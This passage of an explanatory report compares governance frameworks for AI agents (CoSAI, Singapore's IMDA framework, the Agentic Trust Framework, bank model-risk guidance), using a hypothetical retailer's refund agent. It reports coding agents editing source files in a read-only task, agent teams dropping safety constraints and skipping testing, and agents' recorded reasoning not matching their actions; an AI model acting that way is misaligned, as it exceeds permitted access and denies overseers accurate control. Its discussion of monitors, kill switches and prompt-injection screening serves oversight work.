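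A later version may resolve some of these issues. In a July review, CoSAI (2026) reported that a special interest group is continuing the work, but it mentioned no version after 1.0.

### An experiment with teams of AI agents

CoSAI offers no data showing that naming one accountable party prevents failures, but research on teams of AI agents provides some indirect evidence. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams did better on business goals but followed their ethical instructions less well. Agents working on a narrow part of a problem tended to drop constraints that applied to the whole problem.

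In a follow-up study, *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and for remedies. They asked agents to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs, one agent did all the work. In the basic team, a manager agent split the job into eight parts and gave each to a different coder agent. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

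The agents had to choose between two goals, because the software could not both catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a perfect classifier would have had to treat 27 of them to reach 95%, which would have brought the average cost across all 100 patients to $1,445.

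The teams' software caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' software, and the gap varied widely by model. It was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers then had another model read the transcripts. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, less likely to notice the missed patients, and less likely to attempt a repair when they did notice. Across all five models, differences in testing, noticing and repairing accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents.

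Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. In one, the manager named one coder as safety lead, who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety document for the team before dividing the work. The table shows the average gain over the basic team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught.

| Arrangement | Gain over the basic team |
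|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Safety document | 15 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 |
| Safety lead | 26 |
| Safety lead and safety document | 32 |

Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review one another's work or requiring them to report concerns to the manager. The safety lead was only a partial remedy, as it made almost no difference with Opus 4.1.

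The results were weaker on a second task, where agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. A safety lead alone raised the safety score by only 1.5 points over the basic team, which could be chance. The lead and the document together raised it by 8.5 points, compared with 12.4 for a single agent. Testing and repairing explained little of the gap. In a third set of tasks, which involved writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised teams using Opus 4.1 above the single agent's ethics score.

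Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random, so the safety lead caused the gains for these tasks and models. The reason is less certain, because the researchers only observed which teams tested their software. They also treated the single agent's choice as the target. A higher safety score meant treating more patients and spending more money, so a hospital with a fixed budget might not always consider a higher score an improvement.

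### Why the results bear only indirectly on companies

The study cites research with similar findings about people, including work on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency and on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. This makes a parallel with human organisations plausible. But the agents in each team were copies of one model with a common goal and shared files. They had no contracts, budgets or jobs to protect, and nobody could sue them. The retailer and its suppliers, by contrast, have different interests and keep information from one another.

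The safety lead could also change anybody's work, a power no company has over its suppliers. The retailer, for example, cannot rewrite the model it rents. And the lead worked on the software before it was finished, which an accountable party does not have to do.

If the parallel holds, it only partly supports CoSAI's rule. Each coder in the basic team already had its own component, much as each supplier does in the five layers, but the teams still failed because nobody took charge of the whole system. The governance actor is the closest role to a safety lead in CoSAI's framework, but it only has to assign accountability across the layers, not test the assembled system. The retailer could make one manager responsible for testing the refund agent from customer message to payment, and let that manager delay the launch.

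## Singapore's framework for AI agents: duties of teams inside one organisation

CoSAI's detailed tables treat a company's managers and staff as one group. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) sets separate duties for four kinds of team inside an organisation. Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), wrote the framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, whether they build the agents or buy them.

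*What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?*, a legal guide, describes the framework as a set of guidelines that Singapore launched on 22 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Companies follow it voluntarily. Singapore has no AI-specific legislation, according to Mondaq, and instead regulates AI by sector and use.

### Version 1.5 and its four parts

The current version, 1.5, dates from 20 May 2026, with updates on 5 June. IMDA revised the framework after more than 60 companies sent feedback. The new version covers risks from several agents working together, such as a support agent that grants refunds to settle complaints while a revenue-protection agent blocks them. It adds system complexity and the use of agents from outside suppliers to the factors in the risk assessment. IMDA also expanded its advice on human reviewers, technical controls and managing changes,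 and added company case studies.

The framework has four parts:

1. **Assess and bound the risks upfront.** The organisation decides whether a task suits an agent, then limits the agent's tools, data and permissions.
2. **Make humans meaningfully accountable.** It allocates duties among its teams and suppliers, and decides which actions need a person's approval.
3. **Implement technical controls and processes.** It builds safeguards, tests the agent, releases it gradually and monitors it.
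4. **Enable end-user responsibility.** It tells users what the agent can do, what data it can reach and what they must do themselves. It also trains staff and helps them keep the skills that the agent might replace.

Another revision may follow. In October 2026 a minister told Parliament that existing guidelines apply to agents but that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*).

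### Duties of four teams

The second part lists the duties of each team. IMDA offers this list as an illustration, since companies organise themselves differently. The third column matches each team to the three functions.

| Team | Suggested duties | Function | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key decision makers, such as directors and department heads | Set goals for agents, permitted uses, limits on data access, and the approach to risk and escalation | Organisational | The managers who set the $200 limit |
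| Product teams, such as product managers and engineers | Define requirements, build and test the agent, monitor it after release, and teach users | Model, and part of operational | The engineers who built the refund agent |
| Cybersecurity teams | Set baseline security guardrails, model threats and stage attacks | Model and operational | Security staff |
| Users, meaning people who use the agent's output for the organisation's goals | Use agents responsibly, attend training, follow policy and report faults | Operational | Customer-service staff |

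Operations has no team of its own. Product teams monitor the agent after release, so the people who built the refund agent would also judge whether it is working. None of the four lists includes stopping a faulty agent or approving its larger payments, though IMDA recommends both measures elsewhere. The retailer would have to assign these tasks itself, probably to the customer-service manager. IMDA doesn't separate responsible from accountable roles.

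The case study from PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, is more precise. PwC uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports, and divides the work as follows:

- The use case owner confirms that the system serves a legitimate need, and remains accountable for its responsible use and for human oversight.
- The Technology Risk Management Team helps to assess risks and advises on controls.
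- The AI Factory, an internal development team, builds the system, maintains its guardrails and monitors changes to the underlying models.
- Users and subject specialists check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it.

For the refund agent, the head of refunds could be the use case owner. One person would then be responsible for ensuring that somebody is available to approve payments, even though other people approve them.

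IMDA also recommends giving each agent a unique identity and recording which human user, department or supervising agent is accountable for it. A department is a weak choice because no individual is identified, and if a supervising agent is recorded, someone must still be accountable for that agent. A person also should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. For example, a clerk who can refund up to $100 could not authorise an agent to refund $200.

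### Contracts and opaque suppliers

IMDA identifies six roles in the supply chain: model developers, platform providers, tooling providers, system providers (who build the agent), deployers and end users. The retailer is both a system provider and the deployer. The payment company has no obvious place in CSA's or CoSAI's lists, but in IMDA's it could count as a tooling provider because the agent calls its service as a tool.

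CSA lists duties for each of these roles, whereas IMDA advises the deployer to settle the division of duties in its contracts, particularly for security, performance guarantees and data protection. If a contract leaves a gap, the deployer should reconsider whether the agent still fits its risk tolerance.

A deployer may be unable to see what information a supplier's agent relies on, what it infers from conversations or how it stores data. IMDA recommends asking the supplier to disclose the agent's capabilities and data practices, and checking for specific features:

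- access keys that work only for particular tasks
- a separate identity token for each agent
- logs of the agent's tool calls and access history

If the features are missing, the deployer should consider changing supplier, building its own agent or giving the agent less to do. The last option is the most useful for a small company with little bargaining power. If the retailer's software supplier could not provide logs of tool calls, the retailer could send every payment request through its own program and log it there.

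MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, by default allows agents in the software it buys to act only within their own supplier's product. Suppliers test their agents in their own systems, but may not have exhaustively tested what happens when the agents act in someone else's.

A deployer could also pay for an outside test. In October 2026 IMDA announced a testing guide for agents and an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Accreditation would help buyers judge testing firms, which is difficult to do in the British market.

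### Dayos: three tiers for IT requests

Dayos, a Singapore-based company that sells AI automation, uses an agent to handle its own staff's IT requests. Before launch, it scored each type of request on three questions:

- How bad would a mistake be?
- Can the action be undone?
- Is it realistic for a person to review each step?

The scores put each type into one of three tiers, as IMDA describes.

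| Tier | Share of requests | Risk | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Propose an action, adjust it until the user confirms, and close the request without an engineer |
| 2 | 30% | Moderate severity, partly reversible | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
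| 3 | 10% | High severity, hard to reverse | Software releases, security changes, permission changes | Leave the work to people |

A designated reviewer audits a sample of Tier 1 requests biweekly. Dayos argues that this is enough because every Tier 1 action is reversible, so errors do no lasting damage. This argument is convincing for password resets but less so for access requests, because an employee may read a confidential file before Dayos withdraws access that the agent granted wrongly.

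The tiers also depend on the agent sorting requests correctly. It judges the urgency and complexity of each request itself, so it could mistake a Tier 3 permission change for a Tier 1 access request. Dayos could limit the damage by denying the agent's account the permissions that Tier 3 work requires.

The audit relies partly on the agent's recorded reasoning, which IMDA warns may not faithfully explain what an agent did. The reviewer should therefore also compare the request with the change the agent made.

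Dayos reports that it replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study contains no error rates for any tier, so it is better evidence that the method is practical than that it is safe.

The three questions show a weakness in the retailer's $200 limit, which is based only on severity. A $150 refund to a fraudster is a small loss, but the retailer will probably never recover it. Under Dayos's scheme, even small refunds would fail the Tier 1 test of full reversibility. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but it also describes having a person approve only payments above a set amount, so the limit is compatible with its framework. The retailer could make small refunds more reversible by holding each one for a day before sending the money.

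### MSD: five levels and a check at runtime

Dayos lets one agent work in several tiers, depending on the request. MSD uses five levels of agency and appears to give each agent a single level. The level depends on factors such as what the agent may do, what data it can use and how closely people oversee it.

Agents at lower levels go through a light approval process. Middle levels require an AI impact assessment, and higher levels can require testing and a review by the team responsible for the company's overall IT design. A single process for all agents would probably be too slow for a meeting summariser or too lax for an agent that changes clinical documents.

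MSD requires technical measures beyond monitoring for the highest levels. It is building software at its AI gateway, which agents' requests pass through, to enforce company policy while agents run, and it will not enable those levels until the software is in place. The Agentic Trust Framework goes further by setting conditions for promoting an agent from one level to the next.

MSD's rule reflects IMDA's general preference for enforcing limits through software rather than through instructions in a prompt, which an agent may not follow. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, applies such limits to an agent that runs its payroll. Each month, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it.

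### The deployer remains accountable

IMDA says that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee those agents, remain accountable for what the agents do. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, made the same point in Parliament in November 2026: "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us." According to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026), the government's technology agency is building a register of the agents that public bodies use and the officers responsible for them. The government has not yet decided whether a national register is needed.

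Under IMDA's framework, the retailer remains accountable however much freedom it gives the refund agent, whereas CoSAI's approach makes the agent's supplier partly accountable as autonomy rises. The advantage of keeping the retailer accountable is that a wronged customer has an obvious place to complain. The retailer may still have a contractual claim against a supplier whose product failed.

Accountability is less clear inside the company, because IMDA holds both the organisation and the human overseers accountable. A customer-service worker who approves hundreds of refunds in a shift could be blamed for the mistakes of an agent that she did not design and has little time to check. PwC's approach is fairer because the use case owner must ensure that oversight is appropriate.

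### When reviewers trust the agent too much

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has been reliable. IMDA acknowledges that this becomes a bigger concern as agents improve. If the refund agent is right 99 times in a row, a reviewer may approve the hundredth payment without reading it. More approvals can make this worse by tiring the reviewer. IMDA also accepts that people cannot continuously watch every agent at scale.

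Singapore's framework recommends asking for human approval only at significant points, in short requests that explain the risk. For high-risk actions, the reviewer may have to write a justification before approving or rejecting. Reviewers should have expertise in the subject and training in how agents fail, and automatic monitoring should support them. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action by default.

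Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, follows some of this advice. It can read files without approval but must ask before editing them. It also explains complex commands in plain language. If a command looks suspicious, it can ask for approval even when the user has already approved that type of command.

IMDA also suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions (the override rate) and how quickly they respond. A low override rate or very short response times may mean that reviewers are approving everything automatically.

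Neither measure is conclusive, because reviewers also reject few requests when the agent works well, and experienced reviewers work quickly. Suppose 1% of the refund requests above $200 are fraudulent and staff review 50 a month. In about 60% of months, none of the 50 would be fraudulent, so a perfect reviewer would approve them all, just as someone who never reads them would. The retailer could learn more by planting simulated fraudulent requests among the real ones and counting how many the reviewer catches.

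IMDA also recommends looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. The results need careful interpretation, because the reviewer who rejects the most refunds may be the only one checking the requests properly. IMDA gives no figures on how well any of these measures work.

### The three lines in banks

Banks often deal with misplaced trust in one group by having others check its work. In the three lines model, the business owner runs an activity and is responsible for its risks. A separate risk function sets limits and challenges the owner's decisions. Internal audit examines whether both are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

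| Line | PwC's closest equivalent | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Use case owner, with the AI Factory and the users who review drafts | Head of refunds, engineers and customer-service staff |
| Risk function | Technology Risk Management Team | A fraud-risk manager outside the refund team |
| Internal audit | None listed | An internal auditor |

The four teams IMDA describes belong mostly to the first line, though cybersecurity teams do some second-line work when they set rules for engineers. IMDA recommends auditing human oversight but does not require an independent team to do it. A retailer certified to ISO/IEC 42001 would already have internal audits and could extend them to the people who review the refund agent.

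US bank regulators describe similar roles without using the name. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), developers build and test a model, validators assess whether it works as expected, and internal audit evaluates whether the whole process is rigorous. The guidance calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get changes made. PwC's risk team advises on controls, but the case study does not show whether the team could block a launch.

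A small retailer may not be able to afford three separate teams. The Federal Reserve's guidance treats the rigour of a validation as more important than where the validators sit in the organisation. A knowledgeable manager from another department could therefore provide a useful challenge if the head of refunds cannot overrule them.

### What replaced SR 11-7

The main US guidance on banks' models used to be a 2011 Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), jointly replaced it. The Federal Reserve's version of the new guidance is SR 26-2.

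SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the Federal Reserve describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a bank's conventional fraud-scoring model but not an agent that uses the score to decide on a refund. The bank should still determine suitable controls for the agent through its general risk management. Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not enforceable, and regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

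According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. Pape (2026) reported in September, in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, that federal agencies had spent the year putting agents outside their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite. A separate OCC framework for bank examiners (2026) does address agents, under the heading "Super Intelligence". It covers accountability, human oversight, suppliers and internal audit, and includes an illustrative set of risk tiers.

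Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has broader guidelines, dated 7 October 2026, that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to Tan (2026) in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Under these guidelines, boards and senior managers should oversee AI risks and make clear who is accountable for what. *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (CNA, 2026) reports that institutions are also accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide.

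The expectations on oversight and risk management systems start in October 2027, and those on controls across an AI system's life cycle start a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS will consult in 2027 on whether agents need more guidance. MAS has worked with financial firms on a white paper that proposes checking and recording an agent's actions before they take effect. Firms have tested the approach in payments, wealth management and compliance reviews, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026).

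## The Agentic Trust Framework: how much a single agent may do

Like MSD, the Agentic Trust Framework (ATF) grades agents by how much they may do, but it adds rules for how an agent moves up a grade and what sends it back down. Josh Woodruff, founder of the AI governance business MassiveScale.AI, wrote the framework. The main public account is the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework*, published on 2 February 2026. Anyone may use or adapt the framework for free.

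*Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* (Woodruff, 2026) describes ATF as a way to apply the agent-related part of CSA's AI Controls Matrix. ATF fills the gaps in the matrix's customer checks on agents by requiring a spending limit, a separate identity and a way to stop the agent.

### Zero trust applied to agents

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which the system verifies every request, even if the requester is inside the company's network or logged in earlier. John Kindervag developed the idea, and NIST later set it out in a publication on zero trust architecture.

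Agents make a single login check even less useful. A valid credential proves which agent is calling the payment service, but after login a fraudster's message may have changed what the agent is trying to do. CSA therefore trusts no agent by default, whatever its purpose or claimed abilities. An agent earns freedom through its record, and monitoring continues afterwards.

The framework's use of "zero trust" is slightly odd, because an agent with a good record gets fewer human checks. CSA addresses this by requiring more automated controls as human checks decrease.

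### Five elements and 25 requirements

ATF has five elements, each with a plain question and five requirements.

| Element | Question | Requirements | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who are you? | Unique identifier; credentials tied to it; documented owner; declared purpose; machine-readable list of capabilities | Its own payment credential, with the head of refunds as recorded owner |
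| Behaviour | What are you doing? | Structured logs; actions traceable to the agent and session; baseline of normal behaviour; anomaly detection; retrievable reasons for decisions | An alert when hourly refunds double |
| Data governance | What are you eating? What are you serving? | Input format checks; detection of prompt injection; protection of personal data; output checks; records of where data came from | Screening of customers' messages for hidden instructions |
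| Segmentation | Where can you go? | Permitted resources; permitted actions; rate limit; limit per transaction; limit on cumulative damage | The $200 limit, plus a cap on each day's refunds |
| Incident response | What if you go rogue? | Circuit breaker; kill switch; ability to end all sessions; reversal of actions where possible; fallback to a lower level of autonomy | A return to staff approval for every refund |

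Some requirements become mandatory only as an agent gains autonomy. *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026), an article from the compliance software company RuleMesh, gives the rules for data governance. Protecting personal data is mandatory at every level. Injection prevention becomes mandatory once an agent starts recommending actions, and output checks once it can act alone.

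RuleMesh also reports that the baseline of normal behaviour needs at least seven days or 1,000 operations. That is short for a retailer, because a baseline from one week in October would make the rise in returns after Christmas look like an attack.

Segmentation is probably the most valuable element for the refund agent, because its limits hold even if nobody notices a problem. CSA leaves the figures to the organisation, so the retailer has to decide how much it can afford to lose in a day.

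### Why a one-second kill switch is not enough

A person must be able to terminate the agent in under a second, presumably counted from when they press the switch. Noticing the problem takes longer. RuleMesh gives a limit of 60 seconds for an anomaly alert, which somebody then has to read. If the refund agent made one $200 payment every second, it could pay out $12,000 before the alert arrived. A limit of five refunds a minute would reduce that to $1,000.

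Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) makes a similar argument about a different framework. It recommends caps on frequency and spending that take effect before anyone needs the kill switch.

ATF's circuit breaker automatically halts the agent after repeated failures, so it acts faster than a person. But a fraudulent refund is not a technical failure, because the payment goes through. The retailer would need a circuit breaker that also counts suspicious transactions that succeed, such as several refunds to one customer.

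Woodruff recommends testing the kill switch and recovery plans every quarter. CoSAI expects more frequent shutdown tests for its most autonomous agents.

### From Intern to Principal

CSA names its four levels after jobs because it wants organisations to think of agents as "digital employees".

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Minimum time before promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intern | Read data, report and flag problems | Oversee it continuously | 2 weeks |
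| 2. Junior | Recommend actions, and carry them out once approved | Approve every action | 4 weeks |
| 3. Senior | Carry out approved types of action within limits | Receive a notification after each action | 8 weeks |
| 4. Principal | Act alone within its domain and escalate unusual cases | Provide strategic oversight | Top level |

CSA lists refund processing "within limits" as a job for a Senior agent, which matches the retailer's design. But every agent starts as an Intern, so the retailer's agent could not pay refunds on its own for at least six weeks.

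As an Intern, the refund agent reads requests and order records and flags requests that look fraudulent, but it cannot write to customers. The retailer should enforce this limit through the agent's permissions, as a test by RuleMesh illustrates. In March 2026, RuleMesh asked three AI coding agents to assess an application against 118 data protection requirements. It intended the exercise to be read-only, but two of the agents edited the application's source files. RuleMesh's own server offered no tool for editing code, so the agents must have used other tools.

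As a Junior, the agent recommends paying or refusing each request, and a member of staff approves even the $15 refunds. If the agent handles 200 requests a day and each takes two minutes to check, staff spend nearly seven hours a day on checks, which is roughly one full-time employee for four weeks. This may be the most expensive part of the framework for a small retailer.

As a Senior, the agent pays refunds of up to $200 and notifies staff afterwards. CSA argues that real-time notifications let people intervene quickly, but this depends on somebody reading 200 of them a day, including at night. Refunds above $200 still need approval, so the agent works as a Junior for these. But CSA assigns one level to the whole agent, so its scale has the same problem as CoSAI's.

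The refund agent could become a Principal after 14 weeks at the earliest. It would then escalate only unusual cases and could ask for temporary extra access. The retailer has little reason to go this far, since it would probably want to keep the $200 limit. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), an article from the security testing company Invicti, argues that the right level depends on the consequences of an agent's actions as well as its technical ability. For example, a perfect record of summarising documents would be a poor reason to let an agent move money.

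### The five promotion gates

An agent must pass all five gates to move up a level.

| Gate | Intern to Junior | Junior to Senior | Senior to Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: time at the lower level | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Performance: accuracy | No figure | Above 95% | Above 99% |
| Performance: availability | Above 99% | Above 99.5% | Above 99.9% |
| Security validation | Vulnerability assessment and configuration audit | The same, plus penetration testing | The same, plus adversarial testing |
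| Business value | Success measures, a baseline and stakeholder sign-off | The same, plus a calculation of return on investment | The same as for Senior |
| Incident record | No critical incidents | No critical incidents; causes of past incidents analysed and repairs verified | The same as for Senior |
| Governance sign-off | Two approvers | Three approvers | Four approvers |

CSA requires adversarial testing only for promotion to Principal, which is too late for the refund agent. As a Senior, the agent already pays refunds alone, based on messages from people who may be trying to trick it. The penetration test for Senior agents might include prompt injection, or it might cover only the servers and software around the model, so the retailer should explicitly ask for prompt injection to be included.

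The availability figures could also discourage precautionary stops. Over eight weeks, 99.9% availability allows about 81 minutes of downtime, so the agent would fail this gate if the retailer counted a two-hour precautionary stop as downtime.

The last gate assigns responsibility to particular people.

| Who must approve | Intern to Junior | Junior to Senior | Senior to Principal | Possible holder at the retailer |
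|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical owner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lead engineer |
| Business owner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Head of refunds |
| Security team | No | Yes | Yes | Security staff |
| Risk committee | No | No | Yes | Finance director and other senior managers |

ATF is more specific than ISO/IEC 42001, which requires a designated manager to accept the remaining risk but does not link that decision to an agent's autonomy. Each ATF approver can block a promotion, but CSA does not make any of them solely accountable for the result. If the Senior agent pays a fraudster, each of the three people who signed can blame the other two. The retailer could solve this by making the business owner accountable and treating the other signatures as conditions for promotion.

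Nobody from the operational function has to sign. The customer-service manager's staff will receive the notifications and have to stop the agent, so the manager may know better than any of the four approvers whether the team can cope.

### What a clean record proves

To become a Principal, an agent must work as a Senior for eight weeks without a critical incident. At 200 actions a day, the refund agent would complete 11,200 actions in that time.

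Suppose each action has the same small probability *p* of causing a critical incident, independently of the others. The probability of no incidents in 11,200 actions is then (1 − *p*)^11,200, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 11,200, or 1 in 3,700. This is the 95% upper bound on the incident rate. At 73,000 actions a year, eight weeks without a critical incident is still compatible with about 20 a year.

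The true rate may be far lower than this, or even zero. But eight weeks is too short to tell a very safe agent from a fairly risky one, as the next table shows.

| Critical incidents the agent would cause in an average year | Chance of a clean eight weeks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86% |
| 5 | 46% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 20 | 5% |

Handling more requests would not lower the bound on incidents per year. If the refund agent handled 2,000 requests a day, its clean record would cover ten times as many actions, but the agent would also have ten times as many chances to go wrong each year, so the bound would stay at about 20 incidents. To bring it down to one a year, the retailer would need about three years without an incident.

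The calculation also relies on assumptions that are generous to the agent:

- **Incidents are independent.** A fraudster who finds a message that works will send it again and probably share it, so one weakness could cause dozens of wrong payments in a day.
- **Conditions stay the same.** The eight weeks may not include a sale, a new refund policy or a new type of fraud.
- **The retailer notices every incident.** It may discover a false claim about a missing parcel only weeks after paying it, when the agent has already been promoted.

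The result also depends on what counts as a critical incident, which CSA does not define. If the retailer counted only single losses above $10,000, an agent that can pay only $200 at a time would almost never have one, and its clean record would mean very little.

Other schemes count actions as well as time. Agent Control Plane's *Agent Graduation Ladder*, from a small open-source project, requires both a minimum accuracy and a minimum number of completed actions. An agent with 95% accuracy but only ten actions stays at a low level. ATF's published gates set no minimum number of actions, so an agent that made ten recommendations in four weeks could pass the accuracy test if staff accepted them all.

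However, a small number of actions provides little evidence. *Trust Model*, the documentation for another software project, describes a system that promotes an agent after 20 successful runs if nobody has had to reverse any of them. By the same calculation, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The system has two useful safeguards that ATF lacks. It grades each class of task separately and never automatically promotes an agent for the actions that are hardest to undo.

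Spending caps protect the retailer better than any feasible trial period. A daily cap of $2,000 limits each day's loss to $2,000, whether the agent's true rate is one incident a year or 20.

### When the underlying model changes

An agent's track record is evidence only about the system that produced it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a similar scheme for expanding an agent's permissions and warns that an agent can be accurate on Monday and wrong on Tuesday after a change to its prompt or model. The comparison with employees fails here because an agent's model can be replaced overnight while its role and access stay the same.

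According to RuleMesh, the framework resets the trust evaluation entirely when the underlying model changes, a case CSA's article does not cover. RuleMesh also lists two rules for demotion: a critical incident at any level returns an agent to Intern, and three minor incidents in one evaluation period lower it by one level.

The reset is statistically sound but could set an agent back by months. If it sends the refund agent back to Intern, the agent needs at least six weeks to become a Senior again and 14 to become a Principal. If the model provider released a new version every 13 weeks and withdrew the old one, the agent would never reach the top level.

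The retailer also needs to know when the model has changed, which ETSI's standard does not guarantee. It should therefore look for a contract that keeps the model version fixed and requires notice before that version is withdrawn. If both versions are available for a time, the new one could begin its trial in read-only mode while the old one keeps paying refunds.

RuleMesh's account of the reset mentions only the model. A new refund policy in the agent's instructions could change its behaviour just as much, so the retailer would be wise to repeat at least some of its tests after a major change to those instructions.

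### Approval rate as a measure of accuracy

CSA describes the performance test that a Junior agent must pass in two ways. In its description of the level, the agent passes if staff accept more than 95% of its recommendations, but in the table of gates it needs accuracy above 95%. These measures are the same only if staff always judge the recommendations correctly.

Reviewers will not always be right, partly because of automation bias. CSA names approval fatigue as one of the main risks at the Junior level. A tired clerk who approves everything gives the agent a perfect score, which makes it look ready for promotion even if its recommendations were wrong. The retailer could have a second person check a random sample of requests without seeing the agent's recommendation, and base the score on that sample.

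Even a correct accuracy figure can hide the failures that matter most. If 2% of refund requests are fraudulent, an agent that recommends paying every request is right 98% of the time and passes the test for Senior without detecting any fraud. The retailer should also measure what share of fraudulent requests the agent catches and what share of honest customers it wrongly refuses.

The 99% threshold for a Principal has a similar weakness. It allows up to 111 wrong actions in 11,200. If all 111 were $200 payments to fraudsters, the retailer would lose $22,200, and the agent could still pass as long as nobody classified any of the payments as critical.

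### The evidence and the author's interests

CSA offers one example of the framework in use, from an unnamed healthcare IT team. After an automated process with too much access nearly caused an incident, the team introduced an agent as an Intern for two weeks, then promoted it to Junior and measured the quality of its recommendations for four more weeks. By the end of the first month, staff were approving more than 95% of its recommendations without changes.

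The example shows that a team can follow the first steps, but gives little evidence that those steps make an agent safer. CSA does not report how many recommendations the agent made, how many of the approved ones were wrong, or how often incidents occurred before and after. The agent never acts on its own, so the example does not test the Senior or Principal levels. CSA also does not explain why it chose two, four and eight weeks, or 95% and 99%.

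Woodruff has a commercial interest in the framework's success. His company offers help with implementation, training and certification, and CSA's article recommends his book. He describes a "65-point governance gap" between the 79% of organisations that use agents and, apparently, the 14% of agents that had security approval. This gap does not measure anything, because the two percentages come from different surveys and one counts organisations while the other counts agents.

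In *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) announced an agreement to transfer stewardship of the framework to the CSAI Foundation, a non-profit that CSA had launched. Woodruff will continue to lead the framework's development, so his interest remains relevant. CSA has since included ATF in its plans for a wider "Agentic Control Plane", in the June draft *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026).

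As evidence of demand, Woodruff cites two independent implementations within 30 days of publication. One was Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, free software that enforces rules on agents. In 11 days of testing with 11 agents, it made more than 7,000 decisions, each in under a millisecond. This speed is good evidence that checks need not slow an agent down, but the figures don't measure whether the decisions were right.

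Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) compares the toolkit with version 0.9.0 of the framework. Microsoft clearly labels it a self-assessment. Its summary lists 18 requirements as fully met and seven as partly met, but the detailed ratings give 19 and six. Microsoft also concludes in the summary that the toolkit meets every mandatory requirement for a Senior agent, but it rates the toolkit as only partly meeting the requirement to protect personal data, which RuleMesh lists as mandatory at every level. An outside auditor would probably have caught both errors.

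*Implementing the Agentic Trust Framework* (Yami) describes the other implementation, from Berlin AI Labs, in which 12 services cover the five elements. Its performance gate requires accuracy above 90%, which is lower than CSA's threshold for either Senior or Principal. Two developers can therefore both claim to implement ATF while promoting agents on quite different evidence.

No independent body can yet settle such differences. MassiveScale.AI has announced an assessment called ATF Verified and a third-party audit called ATF Certified, but both have only waiting lists, according to Carrington's *The CSA Agentic Trust Framework*. Until they open, a supplier's claim that its agent is "Senior" is the supplier's own opinion, and a buyer should ask for the test results and signatures that support it.

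### Outdated references in the compliance table

CSA includes a table, which it describes as illustrative, linking parts of the framework to clauses in other standards and laws. Some of the references were out of date when CSA published the table.

The table links incident response to Article 62 of the EU AI Act. Article 62 covered the reporting of serious incidents in the European Commission's 2021 proposal, but in the final Act it covers support for smaller companies, and incident reporting is in Article 73. RuleMesh's list of the articles that ATF covers also includes Article 62, along with two others missing from CSA's table, so the error is probably in the fuller specification too.

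The ISO/IEC 27001 references use control numbers from the 2013 edition. ISO and IEC renumbered the controls in 2022, and certificates based on the old edition stopped being valid at the end of October 2025, three months before CSA's article came out.

| ATF requirement | CSA's ISO/IEC 27001 reference | Closest control in the 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
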